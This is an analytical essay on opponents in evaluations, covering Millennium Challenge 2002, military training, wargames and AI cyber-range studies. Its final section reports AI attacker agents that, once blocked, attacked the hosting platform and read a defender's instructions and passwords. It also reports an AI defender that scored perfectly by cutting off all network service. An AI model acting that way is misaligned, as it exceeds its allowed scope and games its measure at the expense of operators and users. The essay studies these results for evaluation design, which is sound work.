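| No shooting down of two American aircraft by terrorists | For one of them, a computer was processing the deployment plan and nobody could interrupt it | Moderate to significant |
| New rules for the night hours on 28 July and again on 29 July | None recorded | Minimal |
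| Orders to Red's forces that bypassed its commander, from 29 July | Blue had not created the conditions for its landings | Very significant |
| No chemical weapons | Out of character for Red's leader; later, secrecy rules | Significant |
| Surrender of two of four disputed islands, 5 August | Blue could not gather enough force to attack all four | Moderate alone, very significant with the other scripting |
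| Red commander's location scripted each day, 5 to 9 August | Blue could not find him | Very significant |

Van Riper did not consider every limit a serious problem. People who call the exercise rigged often cite the rule that Blue could start combat but Red could not. Jones presents it as a general restriction, but in the report it is one of the rules for land forces during the night hours. Van Riper thought the repeated rule changes confused people and sometimes favoured Blue, but he rated their effect on the test as minimal.

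Van Riper objected mainly to what he discovered on the morning of 29 July. Red's chief of staff, George Utter, had assembled Red's staff and was giving them instructions from the exercise director, Brigadier General Jim Smith, instead of Van Riper's. Utter, a retired army colonel, was responsible for relaying Van Riper's orders to the simulation, but he was also a full-time employee of Joint Forces Command, where Smith was his boss. Sean Naylor described the incident at the time in the *Army Times*, in an article that Fabius Maximus' *Recommended reading* (2008) reproduces at length.

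Utter now had two commanders who wanted different things, and one of them was his employer. Van Riper said he gave up command to spare Utter this dilemma, and he stayed on as an adviser. By 1 August Utter was acting as Red's commander.

Messages from the control cell on 29 July show what the new orders involved. Blue was about to land troops, some of them real rather than simulated, and Red's air defences were in the way. Red's crews were first to turn on their radars so that Blue could find and bomb them. The organisers would then switch off whatever had survived.

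After that, the organisers worked out many of the battles backward from the result they wanted. For example, Blue's commander presented a planned special-forces raid on a terrorist group in a daily review as a success for the operational net assessment. According to Van Riper, the information had come from a team in the control cell, and the organisers later changed the story to link the raid to the assessment's database. Six weeks later Cash told reporters that the assessment had led Blue's commander to target two individuals instead of using his conventional forces, and that the commander had emphasised this in a review. If this was the same raid, the organisers were using an event they had scripted as evidence for the concept they were testing.

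### The organisers' case

Kernan argued that Van Riper had mistaken an experiment for an exercise. In Kernan's sense, an exercise measures how well troops carry out known tasks, while an experiment explores an idea. The organisers of an experiment must ensure that certain events occur, or they will learn nothing about the idea. Nextgov (2002) reports that General Peter Pace, the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, drew the same distinction in August, saying that organisers can adjust an experiment to see what happens, whereas an exercise is closer to free play. Kernan admitted that he had used the term "free play" himself and wished he hadn't.

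Using real troops made the schedule rigid. The organisers had C-17 transport aircraft for only 36 hours, because the services needed them for actual operations after 11 September. If Red had contaminated the landing area with a persistent chemical, a real commander would have waited for it to clear or landed elsewhere. Kernan's troops could do neither, because they had no time to wait and could use only certain training areas. The organisers refloated the ships for a similar reason. Zenko told Jones that about a fifth of the forces were carrying out live exercises, which could not have gone ahead realistically without the fleet.

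Some of the events were also meant to test planning. Kernan wanted to see whether new intelligence could reach Blue's commander, and whether the commander could then plan a raid and brief his subordinates very quickly. No suitable occasion arose soon enough in the simulated war, so the organisers created one. Kernan said he was more interested in how the commander planned the operation than in whether it succeeded.

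Kernan also complained that Van Riper, "a pretty slick fellow", knew when Blue would have to do certain things. This worry is reasonable, because a real enemy would not know that the Americans had to land within a particular 36 hours because the aircraft were due back. An opponent who wins by exploiting a test's timetable has found a weakness in the test, but not necessarily in the side being tested.

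Cash complained that Van Riper played Red's leader out of character. The organisers had spent some time creating a personality for the leader, and Cash said that some of the weapons Van Riper wanted to use didn't fit it. Van Riper replied in his report that he had used the personality developed by the command's own enemy specialists, and that it plainly included using chemical weapons if Blue invaded the mainland. It is hard to say who was right without the original character description, but the organisers gave different reasons for objecting at different times. On 29 July they cited the leader's character. On 1 August they said Blue would have had to respond with capabilities too secret for the exercise. In September Kernan spoke about aircraft and persistent chemicals, although Van Riper had asked to use sarin, which evaporates fairly quickly.

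Zenko called Van Riper's specific criticisms devastating, but he also told Jones that Van Riper, in wanting to keep playing, may not have taken the full picture into account. Parts of the declassified report support Zenko's second point. During play Van Riper saw almost nothing of what Blue was doing. He criticises Blue for hardly trying to influence Red's population and soldiers, but he also records that control staff told him afterward about numerous attempts that somehow never reached Red's players.

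The story of the exercise has also become less accurate with repetition. Just Security's *What A War Game Already Told Us About Iran* (2026), written during the war that began that February, says Van Riper walked out because nobody answered his report. He had given up command of the opposing force about two weeks before the report's date. The same article quotes a passage from the official report warning that an enemy with no diplomatic way out may attack first, so the command that ran the exercise did learn at least one lesson from Van Riper's strike.

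The organisers' strongest arguments explain why they interfered, but they do not settle what the results meant afterwards. On that question, U.S. Joint Forces Command's *Millennium Challenge 2002 Final Report* largely agrees with Van Riper. It concedes that Red's free play was "eventually constrained to the point where the end state was scripted", and that this ensured Blue's victory.

### A test for telling constraints from scripts

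An evaluation is scripted when the restrictions on the opponent fix the result, so that the tested side can no longer fail. Every evaluation sets conditions that constrain the opponent somehow, so a list of restrictions cannot show that an evaluation was rigged. The organisers' motives do not settle the question either, since they may have a good reason to script an event.

To tell a constraint from a script, an evaluator first has to write down the question the exercise is meant to answer. They then check whether the restriction leaves the opponent any moves that could produce the unwelcome answer. The restriction is a constraint if it does, and a script if Blue gets the same verdict whatever either side does.

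Suppose a developer hires a tester to cheat a refund agent and allows twenty messages per attempt. The limit is a constraint, because the agent can still pay out wrongly within twenty messages. If the tester succeeds, the developer can put the money back so that testing can continue. This is harmless if the developer records the loss, but the test becomes scripted if the developer also changes the result to a pass.

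The refloated fleet can be judged in the same way. The organisers could have recorded the naval officer's count as the result of the first battle, then restored the ships for a second. *Six Rules for Wargaming* (Anderson and Dilegge, 2015) says that the control cell promised to do roughly this. It reports that the organisers restored the fleet several times, took more capabilities away from Red each time, and then left the earlier results out of the analysis. Anderson and Dilegge belonged to a red team that supported the exercise, so they are hardly neutral. But Van Riper's account of how the control cell reached its figure of four supports the main point, that the control cell replaced the result of the battle instead of only resetting the game.

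The ban on major attacks at night was a constraint, because Red could still attack for twelve hours a day and Blue could still lose. But the exercise could now only show how Blue would cope with an enemy that rarely attacked after 9 p.m. Van Riper's rating of "significant" seems fair, since the ban made the result much less relevant to a real war.

Refusing to let Red use chemical weapons was also a constraint, if the question was whether Blue could defeat a Red that did not use them. The result is then not evidence of how Blue would fare against an enemy that did. Later, on 3 August, the retired general who advised Blue took control of where Red's chemical weapons were located. This came close to scripting any test of whether Blue could find them, because Blue's own adviser now decided how hard they would be to find.

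The orders to the air defences are the clearest case of scripting. If Blue's bombing failed to destroy the defences, the organisers would switch them off, so the landing force would face no air defences whatever Red or Blue did. The plan made sense as a way to get live troops onto the ground within 36 hours, but it could not test whether Blue could land against a defended coast.

The surrender of the islands shows why organisers have to settle what they want to learn first. Removing two of the four islands merely made the task smaller if they wanted to know whether Blue's staff could plan an assault on the other two, but if they wanted to know whether Blue could take all four, they had decided the answer themselves. The surrender also made it impossible to tell why Blue was in difficulty. Van Riper offers three explanations, each of which would have called for a different remedy: the designers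 had made Red too strong, the operational net assessment had failed to show Blue where to concentrate its forces, or the models had left Red with more troops than it should have had.

When outsiders cannot tell whether the tested side could still have failed, the reason given for a restriction is a useful clue. If organisers impose a restriction because the tested side is failing, it is probably a script. The organisers ordered the surrender because Blue could not manage the attack, and scripted the Red commander's location because Blue could not find him. A shortage of night staff, by contrast, would have existed whoever was winning.

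### What Millennium Challenge could validate

Blue's victory could not validate rapid decisive operations, because the hypothesis required a determined enemy and Red was following the exercise director's orders from 29 July at the latest. Van Riper concluded that the organisers could present the event only as a training exercise that might have helped to develop some procedures. Even if Red had been free throughout, Anderson and Dilegge would object that no single wargame can validate a concept, though a series can discredit a bad one.

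The same restrictions do less to weaken evidence against the concept. As with the fixed opponents discussed earlier, taking options away from Red can only make Blue's task easier, so Blue's failures under the restrictions still count. Some of the faults in the models did work against Blue, which casts doubt on the number of ships lost but not on the staff's failure to foresee the attack. Blue also could not find Red's commander with its own reconnaissance, and Red still held its southern mainland even after the scripted battles.

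Some smaller claims hardly depended on Red. Blue's commander stayed in contact with more than 400 planners and subordinate commanders while he flew from Norfolk, Virginia, to join a command ship, except for about 15 minutes when he changed from aircraft to ship. After the original army corps left for Afghanistan, the permanent headquarters, a team of 55, helped another corps prepare to lead Blue at less than two weeks' notice. These results are useful, though the first might have been less impressive if Red had been free to attack Blue's communications.

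The command's recommendations partly followed this division. Kernan said that only two of the four main concepts were ready to go forward. He held back effects-based operations and the operational net assessment, the two that depended most on understanding the enemy. This does not fit well with the idea that the organisers rigged the exercise to approve everything. But Kernan still expected effects-based operations to become the way the United States would fight, and Myers wrote that American forces could conduct rapid decisive operations within the decade if they adopted the command's recommendations. The exercise gave little support to either prediction, because the organisers had scripted its ending.

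Much of the conflict came from running a free contest and a fixed timetable in the same event. Anderson and Dilegge's first rule is never to mix a wargame, an experiment and a live exercise. Kernan said that he would prefer to test such concepts in simulation, where organisers can stop, reset and try again. If the simulated war had been separate from the live landings, Red could have continued its attack while the troops and aircraft kept to their schedule. An evaluator of AI agents can easily make this separation. When an opponent wins, the evaluator can save the result, copy the environment as it stands and let the opponent continue in one copy while the agent attempts the remaining tasks in another.

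## What free-playing opponents have added in training and policy games

When the organisers of Millennium Challenge 2002 took control of Red, they lost most of what the exercise could have taught them about their concept, but this does not show how much a free opponent would have added. Armed forces have used free opponents in training, to make people fight better, and in games for analysts and policymakers, to find what the planners missed.

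Strong evidence for either benefit would compare similar groups that differed only in whether they faced a free-playing opponent. None of the examples below does this. Evidence is moderate if it comes from a comparison in which other things also differed, and weak if it rests on a single event or on accounts from people with a reason to tell a good story.

### Topgun and the air war over Vietnam

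The US military's operational tests predicted that the Sparrow, a radar-guided missile, would hit 71 per cent of the time. In Vietnam between 1965 and 1968, American fighter crews fired about 330 Sparrows and shot down about 27 aircraft, a success rate of 8 per cent. Angevine explains in *Adapting to Disruption* (2020) that nearly all the test targets were drones that flew high and did not manoeuvre, and many had an artificially strong radar echo. Ground crews also took unusual care of the test missiles, and testers blamed misses on poor maintenance or a badly run test.

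The Navy and the Air Force did worse than they expected against North Vietnam's MiG fighters. The Air Force looked mainly for technical remedies. A Navy investigation concluded, among other things, that crews of its main fighter, the F-4, had too little training in air combat. In late 1968 the Navy set up the Navy Fighter Weapons School, known as Topgun, where students fought instructors who flew smaller, nimbler aircraft to imitate MiGs. Air Force crews still practised only against aircraft like their own, under strict safety limits on manoeuvring.

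The table compares MiGs shot down with American aircraft lost to MiGs, before and after a halt in the bombing from late 1968 to 1972. For the earlier period, the Navy figures cover thirteen months and the Air Force figures cover six.

| | Before the halt, from October 1967 | January 1972 to January 1973 |
|---|---|---|
| Navy F-4s | 3 to 6 | 24 to 2 |
| Air Force | 27 to 24 | 48 to 24 |

Watts (2008), in *US Combat Training, Operational Art, and Strategic Competence*, calls the Navy's before-and-after record about as close to a controlled experiment as combat allows, and gives Topgun most of the credit for a 24-fold improvement. The improvement is about eightfold if the baseline includes the Navy's older fighter, the F-8, which shot down six MiGs without loss in the earlier period. The F-8's record still supports the case for training, because its pilots had practised dogfighting since before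 the war, but the F-8 also had guns, which the Navy's F-4s lacked.

The Navy had only two losses in the later period, so two more would have halved its ratio of wins to losses. Still, luck is unlikely to explain the whole gap between the services. They had 98 wins and losses between them in that period, 26 of which were the Navy's. If the services had been equally good and each result independent, the chance of the Navy having two or fewer losses would have been less than one in a hundred.

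The Air Force is a useful comparison but an imperfect one. Angevine describes its kill ratio as declining, yet on the figures in the table it rose from 1.1 to 2. Something other than Topgun must therefore have helped, and the services also differed in several ways that had nothing to do with an opponent:

- **Missiles.** The Navy's newest heat-seeking Sidewinder scored 23 kills in 50 firings, while the Air Force's newest scored 4 in 31 attempts.
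- **Warning.** From the end of July 1972 a new Air Force centre combined radar with intercepted radio traffic to tell pilots where the MiGs were. The Air Force's ratio then rose to almost 4 to 1 without any change in training.
- **Experience.** Navy crews returned for several tours. The Air Force sent its pilots home after a year or 100 missions, and by June 1968 those facing MiGs had on average 240 hours in their type of aircraft, down from more than 500 in 1965.
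- **Formations.** The Navy flew in pairs, while the Air Force kept an older four-aircraft formation in which usually only the leader fired.

Some of these differences count less against Topgun than they seem to. The Navy made 23 of its 24 kills with Sidewinders partly because Topgun taught crews to avoid the Sparrow, which the Air Force used for 30 of its 48 kills. The Navy's ships off the coast also gave its crews good warning, but the Navy had fitted those ships with better radar in early 1967, before its worst results. Navy fliers returning from a second tour said that meeting MiGs was "like Top Gun, only these guys weren't half as good." Air Force crews interviewed after the war ranked the Navy's training first among the reasons for its higher kill ratio.

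This is moderate evidence that training against a realistic opponent improves results, and the best that the military record offers here. It is weaker evidence of how much the opponent contributed by itself, because the course included 75 hours in the classroom as well as 45 in the air. According to the U.S. Naval Institute's *Topgun Getting It Right*, instructors learn to reconstruct a fight from memory, find the mistakes in it and point them out tactfully. Without such a review, a pilot who loses to a good opponent might not learn why.

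### The resident enemy at the National Training Center

The Army followed in 1981 with the National Training Center at Fort Irwin in California. Visiting units spent about two weeks there fighting a permanent opposing force, which GAO put at about 1,500 soldiers in the mid-1980s. The opposing soldiers used Soviet tactics and knew the ground. Lasers fitted to weapons and vehicles recorded who hit whom.

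The centre made it possible to compare units' reports about themselves with their performance against an opponent trying to beat them. GAO's *Army Training* (1991) followed seven battalions through this centre and a similar one for light infantry. All seven did worse than their home evaluations and readiness reports had indicated. Five had reported that they were within 14 days of being fully trained. One artillery battalion, rated fully trained in fire support, never provided effective support during the exercise. Two enemy vehicles destroyed another battalion's operations centre once it stopped moving.

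Training at home differed from training at the centre in more than the opponent. Units at home often trained without smoke, chemical alarms or the loss of their leaders, and some exercises stopped for the weekend. Officers also told GAO that home evaluators toned down their written comments to protect commanders' careers. A battalion could have looked worse at the centre simply because evaluators there had no such reason to be lenient. Some Army officials thought the opposing force was tougher than any enemy the units were likely to meet, so poor results at the centre did not necessarily mean that a unit would fail in war.

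GAO did not choose a statistical sample, but officials throughout the Army told GAO they recognised the pattern. This is moderate evidence that a skilled opponent and independent judges together reveal weaknesses that a unit's own reports miss.

Most of those weaknesses were of a familiar kind. For *Battlefield Realism* (Warnick and Smith, 1981), researchers interviewed American troops who had faced a well-trained "Soviet" force in exercises shortly before the centre opened. A Marine unit whose officers considered it well trained lost frequently in the first weeks. The troops needed to do their existing tasks faster and with fewer errors, because the opponent gave them no second chance, but they seldom needed to learn new ones. Warnick and Smith also warned the centre's future managers to resist pressure to "water down" the enemy so that visiting units could look good.

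It is harder to establish whether the training won battles later. Watts credits the Army's quick success against Iraq in 1991 largely to realistic training of this kind. But GAO's *Operation Desert Storm* (1992) points out that units varied greatly in proficiency when they arrived, and that the delay before the ground war gave them more time to train. The evidence from 1991 is therefore weak. The Defense Science Board's *Training for Future Conflicts* (2003) attributes the centres' success to combining a realistic fight, thorough measurement, frank reviews and weeks of repetition, and warns that the skills fade within months. Four of the seven battalions GAO studied did little or no unit training in the three months after they went home.

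An organisation can also see a weakness and not fix it. The Dupuy Institute's *NTC Exercise* (2017), which is one observer's recollection, describes a brigade at Fort Irwin losing several helicopters around 2000 when it landed troops where the opposing force was waiting. The observer understood that American forces tried much the same thing outside Baghdad in 2003, with similar results.

More than 16,000 troops from a dozen NATO countries took part in Estonia's Hedgehog 2025 exercise in May 2025, and Ukrainian drone operators with recent experience of war joined the side playing the enemy. A *Wall Street Journal* opinion column reported in February 2026 that a team of about ten Ukrainians had notionally destroyed 17 armoured vehicles and made 30 strikes on other targets in half a day. Many of the troops they attacked had reportedly not hidden their tents and vehicles.

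The result is plausible, since the Ukrainians had been doing this in real combat, but the evidence is weak. The strikes were simulated, so the score depended on what the rules assumed a drone would destroy. The published numbers come from one newspaper account, and there is no comparable attack by a less experienced team. They are better evidence that the defenders were careless about drones than of how many vehicles a real attack would have destroyed.

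### Submarines on a floor and an invasion of Taiwan

The Western Approaches Tactical Unit is probably the most popular example of wargaming that changed a war. The Royal Navy set it up in early 1942 to help convoy escorts fight German U-boats. Captain Gilbert Roberts and a staff made up largely of young women from the Women's Royal Naval Service ran games on a floor marked out as the Atlantic. In the usual story, they worked out how U-boats were reaching the convoys, then invented manoeuvres to stop them. *The Wargame That Revealed a Nazi U-Boat Tactic* (Parkin, 2020) tells it this way, and the journal article *The Strength of the Wolf is the Pack* also credits the unit's games with highly effective tactics.

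Carlson (2025), in *Western Approaches Tactical Unit*, disputes much of this. He traces the story to memoirs that Roberts wrote more than twenty years later, in poor health and with a failing memory. Carlson thinks the unit's first famous manoeuvre, Raspberry, was a modified version of one that Commander Johnnie Walker already used at sea. He also finds that German records contradict Roberts's belief that U-boats fired from inside the convoy and then dived. Civilian engineers devised the countermeasure to homing torpedoes that Roberts credited to the unit. Carlson also thinks that Roberts, as umpire, skewed a well-known series of games in which a young member of the unit beat an admiral five times.

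Carlson does think the unit was an excellent school. About 5,000 officers took its one-week course, most of them with no previous training in fighting submarines. But many other things improved in the Atlantic around the same time. *The Royal Navy and Organizational Learning* (Sloan, 2019) describes how convoys in 1940 had only one or two escorts, which turned back a few hundred miles west of Ireland. By mid-1941 escorts were crossing the whole ocean, and two new bases in Northern Ireland opened in February 1942, just before the unit's first course. Without a comparison between escorts whose officers had taken the course and those whose officers had not, there is only weak evidence that the games saved ships. There is even weaker evidence that free play revealed the German tactic.

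The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a think tank in Washington, ran a wargame twenty-four times for a 2023 report, to avoid relying on one memorable game. The game simulated a Chinese invasion of Taiwan in 2026, and players on each side chose their own moves. The organisers settled combat mostly with written rules, calculations and dice. Between runs they varied conditions such as whether the United States intervened, how far Japan let it use bases there and how well American missiles worked against ships.

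China's invasion of Taiwan failed in most of the games, but the United States and Japan lost hundreds of aircraft and dozens of ships, typically including two American aircraft carriers. When Taiwan fought alone, China won. Similar results recurred with different players and assumptions, which makes them more credible than the result of any single game. They are moderate evidence about which assumptions matter if the combat rules are roughly right, because an error in those rules would affect all 24 games.

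The CSIS games provide much less evidence about what the free opponent added. To measure that, CSIS would have had to run the same scenarios against a scripted Chinese side and see which conclusions changed. The organisers also divided the 24 games among many sets of assumptions, so each set was played only a few times.

### Two games for people who could act on them

In September 1964 the Pentagon ran a game called SIGMA II-64 about whether bombing could make North Vietnam stop supporting the insurgency in the South. The players included McGeorge Bundy, the president's national security adviser, and General Curtis LeMay, the head of the Air Force. In the game, the bombing did not make North Vietnam stop, and the United States moved towards a larger ground war. In March 1965 the US government began a sustained bombing campaign and landed its first combat troops in Vietnam.

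SIGMA is weak evidence for free play, even though its outcome resembled the war that followed. Americans played the North Vietnamese, and the resemblance may have been luck, since this was only one game. Some officials already doubted that bombing would work, so they may have learned nothing new from the game. It does show fairly clearly that senior people can take part in a discouraging game and carry on with the policy.

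Proud Prophet, a large game held in June 1983, supposedly had the opposite effect. Its players used actual American war plans for a conflict with the Soviet Union, and Secretary of Defense Caspar Weinberger and General John Vessey, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, took part. According to the political scientist Paul Bracken, limited nuclear strikes in the game failed to stop the fighting and led to an all-out exchange that killed about half a billion people. Bracken credits the game with turning officials away from the idea of fighting a limited nuclear war.

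The evidence that Proud Prophet changed policy is weak. Much of the record is still secret, and officials had plenty of other reasons to become more cautious in the following years, including a dangerous period in relations with Moscow that autumn. No game can settle whether limited strikes would really escalate like this, because there has been no nuclear war to check the players' choices against.

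### Schelling's argument about lists

Thomas Schelling, an economist who worked on crisis games for American officials during the Cold War, gave the best-known reason for using a live opponent. He argued that planners, however rigorous or imaginative, cannot list the things that would never occur to them. Another person might think of some of those things, and an opponent has a reason to look for them.

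This is true almost by definition, but it shows only that a second person can add to the list. The opponent will also miss things, including many of the same things if both sides went to the same schools and read the same intelligence. By 2003 the American military had practiced against resident opposing forces for more than twenty years. Yet Angevine recalls that Lieutenant General William Wallace, whose troops were then fighting irregular forces in Iraq, said the enemy "is different from the one we'd war-gamed against."

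Evaluators of an AI agent can roughly estimate how many weaknesses they have missed by using two opponents who work separately. Suppose one team finds 12 ways to cheat a refund agent, and a second team finds 10, including 6 of the first team's 12. This suggests that the second team finds about half of the ways that exist, so the total would be about 20. Together the teams have found 16, so about four remain. Biologists use the same calculation to estimate how many fish are in a lake.

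The estimate assumes that the teams search independently and that every weakness is equally easy to find. If both teams try the same obvious tricks first, their lists will overlap more and the estimate will be too low. Two teams from one company could produce nearly identical lists and miss the same weaknesses, so a large overlap does not mean that the search is complete. The calculation is best used as a warning that a lot probably remains to be found when the overlap is small.

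Schelling's argument also leaves out much of what opponents do in training. The Marines whom Warnick and Smith describe knew that they had to choose good defensive positions and open fire at long range. They discovered that they were too slow at both when under attack, and they would not have learned this from a complete list of the enemy's moves.

### The case against learning from games

Even if every story above is true, one can still doubt that free opponents improve decisions. League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, observe that small numbers of runs and uncontrolled variables are normal in wargaming, and that most of the supposedly analytic games they reviewed had neither enough control runs nor a proper measure of statistical significance. If a planner loses one game, the cause may be the plan, the opponent's skill, a tired player or the dice.

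League and Dawson give an example from their work with AI players. In two versions of a border crisis between nuclear powers, both sides avoided war. In a third, the organisers told one side to settle the dispute on its own terms, and nuclear weapons were used. League and Dawson ran each version only a few times and say they cannot tell what caused the difference. But someone who saw only the third version could easily have concluded that the players were reckless, when the instructions may have been the cause.

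People also behave differently in a game, where nobody will die. League and Dawson say that games push players strongly towards action, in a way that real crises do not. An official who has given up a day for a game probably wants something to happen in it, whereas the same official in a real crisis may be glad to wait. This matters most for policy games such as SIGMA and Proud Prophet, which organisers run largely to study players' willingness to take risks. It matters less at Topgun, because a pilot who cannot see the aircraft behind them in training is unlikely to see it in war.

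Selection is probably the hardest problem. People remember SIGMA because the war went badly and Topgun because the Navy's results improved. They have less reason to retell a game that warned of a disaster that never came, or one whose free opponent found nothing. Carlson's account of the Western Approaches unit shows that people can exaggerate even a real success as they retell it.

Nobody can work out how often games produce correct findings from famous games alone. That would take a register of each game's findings, recorded before the outcome was known and including those that turned out to be wrong. Secrecy and cost make such a register difficult to keep for war plans. A company that tests AI agents could keep one for every opponent it hires, then compare the weaknesses each opponent reported with the losses after release.

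## Cyber evaluations with and without defenders

Evaluators of AI agents can run the same agent with and without a free opponent, a comparison that the military examples lack. They have made the most progress on this with hacking, where the agent under test is usually the attacker and the missing opponent is the network's defender.

### How a cyber range works

A cyber range is a simulated computer network where people or AI agents can practise attacks without harming anyone. Evaluators build one by setting up computers with accounts, services and weaknesses. They give the agent a starting point, often access to a machine inside the network, and a goal, such as control of the server that manages everyone's passwords. The agent then has to find out which machines exist, get into one of them, use it to reach others, and so on. Evaluators count the steps it completes, the machines it takes over,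 or the "flags" it collects, which are files hidden on the target machines.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) used to rely on capture-the-flag challenges, which are single hacking puzzles from public contests. *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* (Ghanem, 2025) explained that these puzzles were too simple and represented defensive monitoring poorly. One of the ranges that AISI built instead, The Last Ones, has 32 steps, from a first look around a company network to complete takeover. *AI “Watershed Moment” or expensive pen tester?* (Bowley, 2026) reports AISI's estimate that a human expert would need about 14 hours to finish it. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to do so. The model started inside the network, which had no security monitoring or defensive tools.

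AISI names three features of well-defended networks that its ranges have lacked: active defenders, defensive tools and penalties for raising alerts. Defensive tools make the environment harder, but many only apply fixed rules. To penalize alerts, evaluators would deduct points or end the run when the agent set off an alarm, which would give the agent a reason to avoid detection. Only an active defender is an adaptive opponent, because it can work out what the agent is trying to do and change the network to stop it.

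### Zero Energy and the Astra models

On 1 December 2026, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* reported results from its hardest range so far. Zero Energy simulates a company that does sensitive research and, unlike earlier ranges, contains no deliberate route for the agent to find. The table lists these results beside those that *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* reported for *The Last Ones* and for Cooling Tower, a simulated industrial control system.

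| Range | Model | Runs solved |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, first version | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

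GPT-6 Astra also began a twelfth run, which an unrelated fault cut short. The agents received only a goal. They had to gain administrative control of the research department's Windows machines, and did so partly through original security research, which AISI had not seen in its ranges before.

Zorz (2026) describes the test conditions in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards against hacking. The range had one of the missing features, automated protection on its machines, but no person or AI responded to incidents. A Windows feature that protects stored passwords was off because it worked badly inside the simulation, and the software lacked recent security updates. A mistake in the router's settings also let the agents reach internal services without first breaking into the machines on the network's edge.

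The task may also have been harder because the agents had no internet access and the network was small, with no cloud services, real users or forgotten old machines. A small network gives an attacker fewer ways in, though it also leaves less to search.

Twelve successes in twelve runs show with 95 per cent confidence that GPT-6.2 Astra solves this range at least 78 per cent of the time. But more runs would not show how often it would succeed if someone were monitoring the network. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) likewise says that more runs would not show whether the model could avoid detection, keep its access or do real damage on a live network.

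### What AI defenders changed

In *Dynamic Cyber Ranges*, Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues (2026) attacked the same networks with and without AI defenders. Most of the team work for Alias Robotics, which makes one of the two defender models, and some work for CYBER RANGES, which supplied two of the four networks.

The attacker in these comparisons was always Claude Opus 4.6. It was given a starting point but no map of the network. The defender was either another copy of Opus 4.6 or alias2-mini, a smaller model from Alias Robotics. Defenders could change passwords, block addresses and isolate machines. On the two networks from CYBER RANGES, they also had a full map, every administrator's password and a 30-minute head start.

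| Network and defence | Attacker's result with no defender | Against Opus 4.6 | Against alias2-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 machines, one of them defended | 6 of 6 flags | 4 | 4 |
| 6 machines, all defended (two arrangements) | 6 of 6 flags | 0 and 0 | 0 and 0 |
| 30 machines, one of them defended (three placements) | 20 of 30 flags | 18, 20 and 21 | 18, 20 and 20 |
| 30 machines, all defended (two arrangements) | 20 of 30 flags | 0 and 0 | 0 and 0 |
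| Company network | 11 of 13 machines | 6 | 11 |
| Military network | Full control | 0 machines | 0 machines |

According to the abstract, defenders reduced attackers' success to between 0 and 55 per cent. The higher figure seems to come from the company network, where the attacker took 6 machines instead of 11. But in nine of the table's 20 results with a defender, the attacker achieved between 67 and 105 per cent of what it achieved without one. Of the other 11 results, ten are zero and one is 55 per cent. Each result appears to come from a single run, and Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues say that defences vary enough between runs to require statistical evaluation.

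Defending one machine made little difference because the attacker could go around it. On the network of 30 machines, for example, ten web servers had the same weakness, so an attacker locked out of one could still use the other nine.

Defending every machine stopped the attacker completely, but on the larger network the defenders did this by blocking traffic until no server was reachable, which would also have cut off the company's customers and staff. The evaluation had no penalty for this, so the defenders still got a perfect score.

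The attacker took no machines on the defended military network, but it also had less time there. Taking full control of the undefended network required about 48 hours over several sessions, while the defended runs ended after 6 hours 53 minutes and 4 hours 39 minutes. In the first undefended session, which lasted 4 hours 10 minutes, the attacker took only three machines, so a fairer comparison is probably three machines against none. More time might not have changed the result, though, because the researchers stopped the defended runs when the attacker was no longer making progress.

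In one of those runs, the defender, Alias2-mini, hardly contributed. It put its blocking rules on its own machine, watched the wrong part of the network and never noticed the attack. The attacker failed mostly because the network already had strong passwords and limits on repeated logins. In the other, Opus 4.6 noticed the attack after 32 minutes and shut the attacker out 16 minutes later. The attacker then spent about six hours trying to get back in. This run is the study's best evidence that an active defender can stop an attack.

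On the company network, the Opus 4.6 defender mainly delayed the attack, which took 12 hours 9 minutes, compared with 4 hours 11 minutes in the better of two undefended sessions. The fall from 11 machines to 6 is weaker evidence of the defender's effect, because the other undefended session also ended with 6, after several workstations crashed.

The attacker still won on the company network because the defender, Opus 4.6, made a mistake. It changed all the staff's passwords but left the factory password on the monitoring system, which had recorded the commands containing the new passwords, and the attacker read them there. An undefended range cannot reveal this kind of mistake. Alias2-mini noticed the attack on the same network after about 20 minutes, compared with two hours for Opus 4.6, but the early detection did not help because the model left the important passwords unchanged and later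 locked itself out of its own machine.

Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues think their results overstate how easily defenders detect attacks, because the attackers were noisy despite instructions to be stealthy. When defenders blocked them, some attackers instead attacked the platform that hosted the range. In one early run, the attacker read the defender's instructions, including passwords, on a machine they shared. The team then put the attacker and defender on separate machines and declared the platform out of bounds.

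### How much depends on the range

In June 2026 much of the same team published a second set of runs with defenders in *Synthetic APTs* (Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues, 2026). They instructed Opus 4.6 to imitate five hacking groups linked to Russia, China and North Korea. Each imitation attacked a company range and a military range, once with Opus 4.6 defending and once with alias2-mini, for a total of 20 runs. All ten attacks on the company range succeeded, and all ten on the military range failed or stalled.

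This result is very unlikely to be luck. Randomly dividing ten successes and ten failures between the two ranges would produce a split this clean about once in 92,000 tries. The range mattered far more than which group the attacker imitated or which of the two models defended.

The study doesn't measure whether having a defender had any effect, because it compares two defenders with each other and includes no undefended runs. The time limit may also explain much of the difference between the company and military networks. Attackers had about five and a half hours. In the earlier experiments, an undefended company network fell in about four hours and an undefended military one in 48. But an attacker facing no defender did take three military machines in the first four hours, and Balassone and colleagues count three machines as a compromise if the attacker reached them by moving through the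 network. The defenders may therefore have prevented some compromises. Undefended runs of the same length could confirm this.

Recording only success or failure also hides how much the successful attacks varied. They took over between 2 and 12 machines, and a good defender might account for some of that spread. There were only two ranges, and they differed in layout, passwords and much else, so nobody can tell from these runs which feature protected the military one. Separating the effect of the range from the effect of the opponent requires several ranges and several opponents, as well as some runs with no opponent.

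In eight of the ten successful attacks, the attacker took over the defenders' software for managing machines and used it to control the network. Defensive tools therefore do not always make an attack harder, particularly if nobody has secured them.

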